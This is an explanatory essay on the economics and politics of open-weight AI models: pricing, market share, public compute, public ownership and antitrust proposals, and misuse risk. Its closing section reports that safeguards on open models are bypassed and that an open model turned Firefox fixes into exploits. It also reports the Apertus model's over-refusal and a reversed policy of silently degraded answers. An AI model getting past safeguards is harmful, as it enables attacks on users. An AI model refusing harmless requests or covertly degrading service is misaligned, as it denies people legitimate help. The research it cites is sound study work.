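Open models are becoming harder to inspect independently even as more people use them, because more of the popular ones come without the training data that inspectors need. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

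### What has happened to prices

Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in the 45 months to September 2026. It gives open models much of the credit. In Mozilla's account, which Shrivastava (2026) summarizes in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices sharply within a few months in 2024, and the rest of the market had to respond.

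Open models did not cause the whole fall in prices. Better chips and more efficient software would have lowered costs anyway, and closed companies also undercut each other. In one case, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its entry-level model, by 80 percent. The Taiwanese commentator 張 (2026), in *2026 Ai開源模型逼近巨頭 獲利鴻溝卻難跨越*, attributes this cut to pressure from cheap open models and reports that use of Luna then grew about tenfold.

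The average price that Vercel's customers paid per token fell 13.6 percent in July 2026 because they moved work to cheaper models, many of them open. Sellers had hardly cut their prices, and the average would have stayed roughly flat if customers had kept June's mix of models.

The same figures show that this pressure has limits. In July, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of every other developer's, up from 3.4 times in June. The company collected 65 percent of all spending on the gateway for 30 percent of the tokens, and more than 80 percent of spending on coding agents, which write and test software largely by themselves. Customers could leave by changing one line of code, so lock-in can't explain much of that premium. They were probably paying for quality on difficult work, where there is the most room for a model to do better.

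Open models may not stay as cheap, either. DeepSeek raised its list prices in August 2026, with output rising to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous price. Mozilla describes this as the first such increase by an open developer. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, other hosts can undercut it if they can run the model for less. Vercel reports that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token and still won substantial business. Open models had begun to compete for more valuable work, but at higher prices.

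### Shares of use and revenue

People often cite Mozilla's 2026 report for the claim that open models handle about 20 percent of AI use but earn only 4 percent of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats both figures and concludes that users benefit from lower costs while the models' maintainers earn little. Both figures come from Nagle and Yue's study of OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, between May and September 2025. Mozilla's announcement of the report gives the same 4 percent of revenue but puts open models' share of use at "roughly a third", a figure from late 2025.

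OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market for running language models. Nagle thinks its customers are unusually willing to try open models, so 20 percent may be too high for the market as a whole. But gateway data excludes models that organizations run on their own machines, so the figure may instead be too low.

Open models' small share of revenue mostly reflects their low price. In Nagle and Yue's data, a million tokens cost $1.86 on average from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one. At those prices, open models supplying a fifth of the tokens would bring in about 3 percent of the revenue. This makes it harder to recover the cost of training an open model. But low prices are also how open models would restrain closed companies, so a small share of revenue doesn't show that they have failed to do so.

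Open models' share of use has since grown quickly. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models passed half of Vercel's volume in August 2026.

| Gateway and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% | Nagle and Yue |
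| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 65% | n/a | 張 |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | n/a | Kitson |

Token counts can be a misleading measure of popularity because coding assistants and other agents use huge numbers of tokens for a single task. In June 2026 the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open, but American closed providers still received more individual requests, as Shrivastava notes. In August DeepSeek passed Google on requests as well.

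Most businesses buy AI in other ways, and they are shifting to open models more slowly. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, 6.1 percent of the customers that bought AI paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise" but finds nearly exponential growth at the companies that specialize in hosting open models.

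The leading closed companies have grown despite all this. Menlo surveyed 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026 and estimated that companies' spending on AI had risen from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. The share going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50 to 69 percent, while the share of open models rose from 11 to 19 percent. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic's success, but Anthropic's own figures also show growth. Patience reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue had reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second.

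If both the leaders and the open models gained, other sellers must have lost share. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that closed models without a clear lead in capability no longer have a place in the market, because buyers can use the best model for hard tasks and a cheap open one for the rest. This has hurt even Google at the cheap end. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, as DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter. Open weights may therefore protect the very top companies from some closed competitors, because a firm that might have become a rival to Anthropic by first selling a cheaper, slightly weaker model now has to compete with free models.

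Nagle and Yue found that users often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests. They estimate that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. However, they extrapolated from one small gateway and left out the cost of switching, and standard tests don't measure some qualities that buyers pay for. Mozilla, for example, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent of the facts scattered through a very long text, while the open DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 percent. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and signed the July letter.

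Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that support matters a lot to whether a model reaches everyday use. Open models got there 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The gap was 16 points among companies with more than 1,000 employees, because large companies can pay a closed vendor to help with installation, security and maintenance. Projects of any kind reached everyday use 67 percent of the time when an established vendor supported them, compared with 33 percent when companies built them alone. Better hosting and support for open models could therefore lower the price ceiling even if the models didn't improve.

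### Who supplies the open models

Longpre and colleagues examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Then Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion drew in thousands of hobbyists and online groups, who published their own versions. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about a fifth to more than half.

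Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. Individuals and online groups with no clear nationality had more than half. Hugging Face (2026), however, puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41 percent.

Such figures depend heavily on how researchers count adapted copies. The most downloaded publisher of new models in Longpre and colleagues' ranking was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers. It had 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek's own page. Crediting each copy to the company that trained the original makes the supply look much more concentrated. Longpre and colleagues also warn that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be starting a new consolidation.

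Spending is even more concentrated. In Menlo's survey, 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese models, and 61 percent went to Moonshot's Kimi alone. Llama, the most used Western model, had 7 percent. An American company that adopts open weights to avoid depending on OpenAI may come to depend on Moonshot for its next upgrade.

### The critique from the left

In a 2023 paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, Widder and colleagues accept that the most open AI systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend them. But they argue that this openness won't democratize AI or create real competition, because the resources needed to build and run large systems remain with a few companies even when models are released openly.

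According to the paper, building a model takes vast amounts of data, many people to prepare it, and expensive computing power. Even nonprofit projects that publish everything usually rent their computers from large technology companies. Whoever trains the model also makes what the paper calls "editorial" decisions, such as what material to include, and people who download the finished weights inherit those decisions. They can adjust the model but can't afford to train a new one from scratch.

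The next obstacle is the cost of running a model. Publishing a large model's weights doesn't make it cheaper to serve to millions of people, so only organizations that can pay for the computing can reuse it on that scale. Most open-source software, by contrast, could run on an ordinary computer.

Widder and colleagues also argue that companies profit from openness by shaping what others build. Volunteers find faults and add features for free, and the company can use their improvements in its own products. If enough developers adopt its tools, those tools become the standard. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, the free software that most researchers use to train models. Widder and colleagues were struck that the companies supposedly threatened by open AI were among those lobbying loudest to exempt it from European regulation. They conclude that openness could even increase the largest companies'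 power unless governments check it by other means.

In a February 2026 interview in *Open Source*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says that open-source AI owes its good reputation to open-source software, which arguably did decentralize power (Whittaker, 2026). She accepts that a factory may need a local model to keep its data confidential, and Signal itself runs a small open model on users' phones to blur faces in photographs. But she argues that none of this weakens the established companies' distribution networks, economies of scale or power to set standards. She says governments outside the United States and China are understandably anxious about depending on either country, and that "openness" reassures them without making them independent.

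Concentration is greatest in chips and cloud computing. Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud capacity. Open weights increase demand for all three. 張 expects the main beneficiaries to be cloud companies and hosting platforms, which have enough customers to keep their machines in use. A single business that buys hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3 may pay more for idle machines than it would have paid for a closed service.

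In Vercel's data for July, customers used 59 percent more tokens than in June and paid less for each, but their total spending rose 37 percent. When models become cheaper, people use them more, which requires more computing. A price ceiling on models can therefore move profits from the companies that train them to the companies that sell the hardware. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can also earn money from hosting whichever models customers choose.

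The essayist Tim Scott makes a similar argument about the letters of July 2026 in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). The open-weights letter and the statement on pacing frontier AI appear to ask for opposite things, but Scott thinks they lead to the same future, which he calls a two-tier arrangement. Adaptable models would embed AI throughout the economy and public life, while a government-backed system for managing the frontier could make a few companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules.

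Scott's argument about wide use is stronger than his argument about pacing. Greater use increases dependence on whoever supplies the computing, even when every model is free. On pacing, however, a government can take technical advice from AI companies without letting them write the rules, and having no rules would leave the same companies in charge of the frontier.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

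Meta's changes of strategy are a useful test of how far openness depends on one company. In 2023 and 2024, Meta was the most important Western publisher of weights, and its Llama 3.1 helped bring prices down. Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that giving models away suited Meta's business. Llama then fell behind its rivals, and Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that open models' share of the business market had fallen from 19 to 11 percent. Meta kept its most capable new models closed.

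Meta returned to open weights in August 2026. In October it released a closed model, Muse Wonder, its first to match the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open model so far. Patience points out that the free model will be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the paid one, and this limits what Meta can charge.

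Widder and colleagues were right that a company could stop publishing for its own reasons and that users would have no say. Yet open models kept pressure on prices after Meta retreated. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published models that were better than Llama, and open models' share of the business market was back at 19 percent by September 2026. The price ceiling depends on at least one capable developer being willing to publish, whether or not that developer is Meta.

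Developers could stop publishing competitive open models. Publishing weights helps a developer that is behind win users, but once it catches up, it could sell its model at frontier prices instead. Moonshot already restricts large hosts, and DeepSeek has raised its prices. If training costs keep rising while open models earn a small fraction of the revenue, a few developers could decide at about the same time to keep their next models closed. Customers would still have the old weights, but those would limit the prices of closed models a little less each month as closed models improved.

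### The layers where each side is right

Defenders of open models have good answers to parts of the critique. Widder and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, with few exceptions, only a handful of large technology corporations could build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have since built models close to the frontier, despite American limits on their chip supply. These companies are well funded, some with help from the Chinese state, so more companies can now build such systems, but ordinary universities and hospitals still can't.

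Capable models have also become easier to run, in some cases without renting cloud computing. Mozilla found that, on a widely used index of model quality, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

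Mozilla's president, Surman (2026), argues in *Mozilla President* that an open-source "rebel alliance" could break Big Tech's grip on AI. Mozilla often recalls how open-source browsers stopped one company from controlling access to the web. But frontier models, unlike browsers, are expensive to copy and run, and Mozilla's own report identifies another place where control may become concentrated.

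A *harness* is the software that lets a model remember earlier work, use tools and take actions. Independent developers once made better harnesses than the AI companies. In one case, an outside harness beat a company's own by almost 22 points on a coding test, but within two months the company had adapted its harness to its newest model and taken the lead. A company that controls both the model and the harness can fit each to the other, which supports Whittaker's point about tools and standards.

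Who chooses the model for each job also matters. Google's new Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each task. Patience argues that whoever makes that choice for a business owns the customer relationship. A platform company could use open models for most of the work, retain the customer, and keep much of the savings.

| Layer | Effect of open weights by late 2026 | Who is closer to right |
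|---|---|---|
| Chips | More demand for the same few suppliers | The critics |
| Cloud and hosting | Customers can change hosts, and small models need none, but large clouds profit from open models too | Mostly the critics |
| Training new models | More developers, chiefly Chinese companies | Each in part |
| Models for routine work | Much lower prices, and a large and growing share of use | The advocates |
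| Models for the hardest work | High prices and most of the spending still go to closed companies | The critics, while the quality gap lasts |
| Tools and customer relationships | Users can swap models, but large companies are combining models with their own tools | Mostly the critics |

The price ceiling applies only to what a company sells, so it doesn't restrict how the company uses a model it keeps for itself. A developer that earns little from routine work can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research or find weaknesses in other people's software, and having older published weights gives outsiders no control over that.

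## Could public compute, public models or antitrust spread power instead?

Publishing weights makes routine AI cheap, but it leaves chips, cloud computing and the hardest work largely with a few companies. Governments could challenge those companies' power more directly by sharing publicly owned computers, training their own models, taking shares in AI companies, or regulating AI companies as they regulate railroads and electricity suppliers. None of these measures requires publishing a frontier model's weights. A public body could keep a model on its own servers, refuse some users and watch for misuse, as companies with closed models do now.

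| Measure | Who would gain power | Who could still turn a user away | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Researchers and public agencies | Whoever runs the computers | A small US program is becoming permanent; California's has no state budget |
| Public AI option | People who use or govern the public model | The public operator, if it keeps the weights | Switzerland has a model but publishes its weights |
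| 50 percent public stake | A federal commission | The company, under its new co-owner | A Senate bill |
| Nationalization | Congress and federal agencies | The agency | A proposal |
| Utility-style rules | Rivals and business customers | The company, within legal limits | A proposal |
| Research commons | Independent scientists and the officials they advise | The commons and the labs that share with it | A proposal |

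### Shared public computers

Public compute is for people who can't afford the machines to test their ideas about AI. The main American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service.

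That money pays for coordination and support but, as Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains, not for research or new hardware. Federal, academic and private providers supply the computing. NSF counts more than 25 private partners. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. A biologist at a small college can therefore do AI research without joining an AI company, but may still depend on one for computing power.

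California's program, CalCompute, is still mostly a proposal. A 2025 state law on frontier AI safety called for a plan for it, but the state left CalCompute out of the budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then set up the planning consortium itself, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The group expects to report by January 1 on which institutions have computing power and which need it. In November the agency recommended that the state own and operate CalCompute and let independent researchers use it to test advanced models. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verification organizations would fund it.

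Testing models is a sensible use for a small public program, since it takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. But even with public computing power, researchers could test a closed model only if its developer handed it over or gave them access.

### Public budgets and private ones

In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs, and it has also awarded $83 million for shared data systems. Together with the NAIRR center, these programs come to $218 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 29 hours. The comparison is rough because it sets sales against grants and leaves out the computing that NAIRR's partners supply. Still, the programs are far too small to produce a frontier model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks,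 puts the full cost of training one in the billions of dollars.

Switzerland has gone further than most countries, but it too has far less computing power than the companies. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, while companies and governments elsewhere have announced data centers with 100,000, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The latest version of the Swiss public model, Apertus 1.5, had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, which a data center with 100,000 similar chips could supply in under four days. The Swiss team also had to share Alps, and for about two weeks it could train only on nights and weekends because another project needed the whole machine, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

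Public money also goes to the companies whose power it is supposed to check. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Alps around Nvidia's chips, and engineers from both companies are among Coles's co-authors. In June, Governor Gavin Newsom announced half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for California's agencies. In late November, the University of California announced another deal to give students ChatGPT while considering building its own alternative. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) also reports that the state's community colleges have asked for $21 million for their own AI network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of commercial services.

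Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI infrastructure business, does not see this dependence as a failing. He points out that NSF and the Department of Energy have built national computing systems through contractors for decades, and he argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the government cannot duplicate the whole industry. A public body that owns its machines also has more control than one that rents a chatbot. Nvidia can charge Switzerland more for its next computer, but the Swiss decide who uses the current one and for what.

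Whether public AI programs spread power therefore depends largely on what "public" means in each one. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) sorts nine governments' efforts into four models, ranging from outsourced provision to true public options. Dependence on companies is one of the trade-offs among them.

### Apertus and the public AI option

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier want governments to build and run AI models under democratic control and offer them alongside commercial ones. They compare this to a public option in health insurance. Companies could still sell their own models, but they would have to match or beat the public one to win customers. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, give Apertus as their example. They distinguish this kind of model from "sovereign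 AI", a label under which technology companies often sell systems to governments without giving the public any control.

Open-weight models from China already limit what companies can charge for routine work, so a public model whose only advantage was a low price would change little. Apertus instead offers greater openness and stricter limits on training data. ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with Switzerland's national supercomputing center, and have published its weights, training data, code and the charter that guides its behavior. They use only openly available data and exclude pages from websites whose owners have opted out, even if others collected those pages before the owners did so.

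This openness lets outsiders check things that a vendor's customers have to take on trust. For example, Xu and colleagues measured how often the larger Apertus 1.5 refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate rose from 3 percent near the start of its later training to 68 percent by the end. Some of the test's prompts deserve a refusal, so the exact rate means little, but the rise suggests that the model became too cautious. The team released a copy of the model from each stage, so anyone can see that most of the rise came from a step that trains the model on judgments about which answers are better.

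One objection is that Apertus isn't good enough to put pressure on anyone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the 70-billion-weight version scored 56 percent, while Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 85 percent with fewer than half as many weights. The testers switched off step-by-step reasoning in both models. Openness alone doesn't explain the gap, because K2-V2, another fully open model of about the same size as Apertus, scored 73 percent.

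Apertus does better on work that large companies neglect. In a blind test, bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The small version of Apertus 1.5 averaged 77 out of 100, while the European model EuroLLM got 3.5 and a small model from France's Mistral got zero.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The supercomputing center CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and that a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. For customers like these, Apertus is already a public alternative to commercial models. It is not yet one for difficult programming or research, where the leading companies charge their highest prices.

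A public model that competed for that work would need a much larger budget and would be riskier to publish than Apertus. The Swiss can publish Apertus at little risk because stronger models are already free to download. They ask people to accept a use policy before downloading it, but that wouldn't stop a criminal. A public model at the frontier would be as dangerous to publish as a private one. Its operator could instead offer it only as a service. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a similar service for Apertus, which people can use on a website without downloading anything.

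### A 50 percent public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own a half stake in the leading AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of a company's stock on companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts. Those include receipts from data centers and computing infrastructure as well as models, so the tax would reach parts of the industry that open weights hardly affect. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

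A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions it thought harmful and push for better ones. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. But unless the companies started paying dividends on that scale, the fund would have to sell shares to make those payments, and the commission would lose votes each time.

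The bill had no cosponsors in June, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law under Republicans. But the idea of a public stake in AI companies has unusual support. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has also proposed one, without saying how large it should be or what the government would do with it. Newsom and OpenAI's Sam Altman have suggested public stakes too.

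Nathan Sanders and Schneier share the senator's aims but think ownership would put the government on the companies' side. If the fund gains trillions when Nvidia doubles in value, its managers will want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, at home and abroad. The government would have reasons to loosen regulation, suppress competition and promote AI where it doesn't belong. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say those stakes haven't made the companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the government's climate policy. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly objects that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. Other critics told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies abroad.

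Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, answer that voters currently have no say in what these companies build. They can't elect OpenAI's board or vote on whether a model should put accuracy before keeping users engaged. The institute's *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures* (2026), which summarizes their case, notes that other countries combine public ownership with rules against corruption. Half the votes would give the commission far more influence than an ordinary investment fund has, but the commission would have more to lose by using it, especially once millions of households expected a check every year.

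Nathan Sanders and Schneier would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centers use, and would use public models to influence how companies behave. This separation of revenue from control reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because a tax on energy or tokens also brings in more when people use more AI.

### Nationalizing labs that fail

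In August the same two writers proposed full public ownership of the leading labs, but only if investors gave up on them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that investors could do so because a frontier model is expensive to train, loses most of its value within months and competes with free models that are only slightly worse. They would move each company's researchers into something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and turn its data centers into locally or regionally owned utilities with regulated prices.

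An agency with no shareholders would have no stock price to protect, which answers part of their own objection to Senator Sanders's plan. However, the failure they were preparing for did not seem close when they wrote. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, and although a fast-growing company can still be unprofitable and collapse, investors had little reason to pull out.

Staffing would be a harder problem than ownership. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let those who objected leave. Lockwood, responding to an earlier proposal for public AI, thinks governments underestimate how quickly such people leave, and he dismisses the idea of a "more affordable mission-driven staff" in this field. His objection is strongest against nationalizing a healthy company and would lose some force in a crash, when private salaries would fall too.

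Schneier and Sanders also hope that public ownership would make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. They don't say whether "open" includes the weights. If it does, nationalizing a lab would end its owners' control of a dangerous model by giving the model to everyone, including the people advocates of restraint most want to keep it from.

### Antitrust and utility-style rules

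Governments can also limit what owners do without changing ownership. Antitrust law lets them block mergers and act against companies that abuse a dominant position, but cases can take years. Utility-style rules apply before anyone has proved an abuse. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that Lockwood quotes and criticizes, recommends two kinds of utility-style rules.

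*Structural separation* bars a company from owning businesses at different stages of production. The report's example is a railroad that owns a coal mine and can ruin other mines by charging them more for transport. In AI, the rule could keep chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership. *Nondiscrimination* requires a company to serve all customers on equal terms. It could stop a cloud provider from giving its own models cheaper computing, or stop Google's Gemini agent from favoring Google's models when choosing a model for a customer's task.

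Konwinski describes a case that such a rule might have covered. In June 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. The company reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

Lockwood doubts the railroad comparison. Coal is useful without a particular railroad, he says, but a data center is useless without chips, and the chips are useless without a model to run. He also saw fierce competition in AI and feared that regulated American companies would lose to foreign ones. His point about competition applies better to models than to chips, and it is weaker than it was in 2024 because three companies now receive most of what American businesses spend on AI. His concern about foreign companies is more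 serious, since Chinese developers are only months behind and American separation rules wouldn't bind them at home.

Nondiscrimination also conflicts with safety. A closed developer can ban an account that seems to belong to someone designing a weapon, and a duty to serve everyone equally would need an exception for such bans. But the broader the exception, the more easily a company could call a rival dangerous and cut it off. Breaking up companies would also mean that more developers had to agree to any slowdown.

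### A research commons

Officials can't enforce such rules unless they understand frontier models, and most of the people who understand them work for the companies. Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, see this as the root of the problem. They write in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that regulation will fail if expertise remains concentrated inside labs.

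They propose nonprofit institutions that would do frontier research, train scientists and advise governments. These would "sit between secrecy and unrestricted release", spreading knowledge about how models work without always publishing weights or a lab's most valuable secrets. They compare this to patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in return for a public description, and to medicine, where outside experts examine a company's drug before it goes on sale. Trusted researchers might study a closed model's weights on secure machines, under rules that the developer could not change at will. Labs currently choose which researchers get access, what they may study and when their access ends.

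Konwinski, who commented on drafts of their proposal, makes a similar one. He wants a "research commons" with frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He rejects unconditional openness and admits that the commons would never match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to designs and safety methods that the labs have overlooked.

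Sharing knowledge is safer than sharing weights, though it isn't harmless. Someone who learns how to train a model still needs data, staff and thousands of chips. A knowledge commons would therefore be of little use to a lone criminal, but it could help a rival government or a well-funded company catch up.

Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that the labs began with similar hopes. OpenAI was a nonprofit until the cost of research led it to create a for-profit arm, which brought conflicts of interest. To avoid this, they propose permanent support from government, philanthropy and industry. But if the labs supply much of the money, computing and models, the commons may find it hard to criticize them. NAIRR has a milder version of this problem because it has private partners.

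### Public control and the power of the state

Each of these measures takes some decisions away from company executives, and most give those decisions to officials. This can make control more democratic without spreading it more widely. Today OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at least compete with each other, whereas Senator Sanders's commission would hold half the votes in every large American AI company. He says the public must be able to slow AI down, and the commission might achieve that by pressing all the companies at once. The same votes could let an administration use those companies for its own purposes, including surveillance or repression.

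Smaller programs depend on politicians too. California dropped CalCompute from its budget in a single revision. The NAIRR center's deputy director describes its work as aligned with the Genesis Mission, the White House's program for AI in science. A researcher whose project displeases the government of the day may find it no easier to get time on a public supercomputer than on a private one.

Apertus is better protected, because universities run it and anyone can examine its data and charter. Because the Swiss published its weights, people could also keep using the copies they already have if a future Swiss government ordered changes to the model. A public model too dangerous to publish would lack this protection, and whoever controlled its servers could change its rules or cut off its users, just as a company can. The law would have to protect its independence by preventing ministers from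 dismissing its operator at will and by giving outside inspectors access that neither the operator nor the government can withdraw.

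## How much does open release add to misuse?

Anyone who has downloaded Apertus can keep using it, whatever a future Swiss government decides. A criminal who downloads a more capable model can likewise keep using it. How much harm this adds depends on what the criminal could have done without the model. By late 2026, researchers had much better evidence on that question for hacking than for biological weapons.

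### What a developer gives up by publishing

Suppose a criminal asks a closed model to write a program that steals passwords. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and separate filters check both the request and the answer. If the criminal gets past these safeguards, the developer's staff may notice and close the account. They can then fix the weakness for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

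A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of this. The criminal can run a copy where nobody else sees the requests, has no account to lose, and can alter the copy so that it stops refusing. If the developer later releases a safer version, the criminal can keep using the old one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk from models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible" in its July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

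Some control over the largest models remains for a while after release. Most criminals would have to rent the chips for a model as large as Kimi K3, and the hosting company could watch for misuse. But when Ament, Edelman and Barry used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to attack test copies of the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), no company that served the model, including Z.ai, stopped them. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle with time. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's computer matched frontier performance within a year.

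The refusals that developers train into open models have so far been weak even before anyone alters the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a rival product. But AISI, which has no such interest, found that safeguards barely slowed its tests of two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

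### Marginal risk, step by step

A model without safeguards adds little danger if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out how much danger a release adds. The Firefox experiment is a good case for applying them. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026.

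1. **Identify the threat.** Researchers should specify who might attack whom, and how. Here, a criminal with little skill steals files from people who visit a malicious website.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers could already exploit unfinished updates, but they needed time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Firefox has internal protections against such attacks, and Mozilla ships updates every week.
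4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. However, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after they had spent about as much again.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Mozilla could keep fixes private for longer and ship them sooner. It also repaired a separate flaw that the researchers had reported, which should make such attacks harder.
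6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Ament and colleagues attacked copies in a laboratory, not real users, and make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

The added risk in this case looks real, though Mozilla can reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most couldn't show how much open models added to what people could already do.

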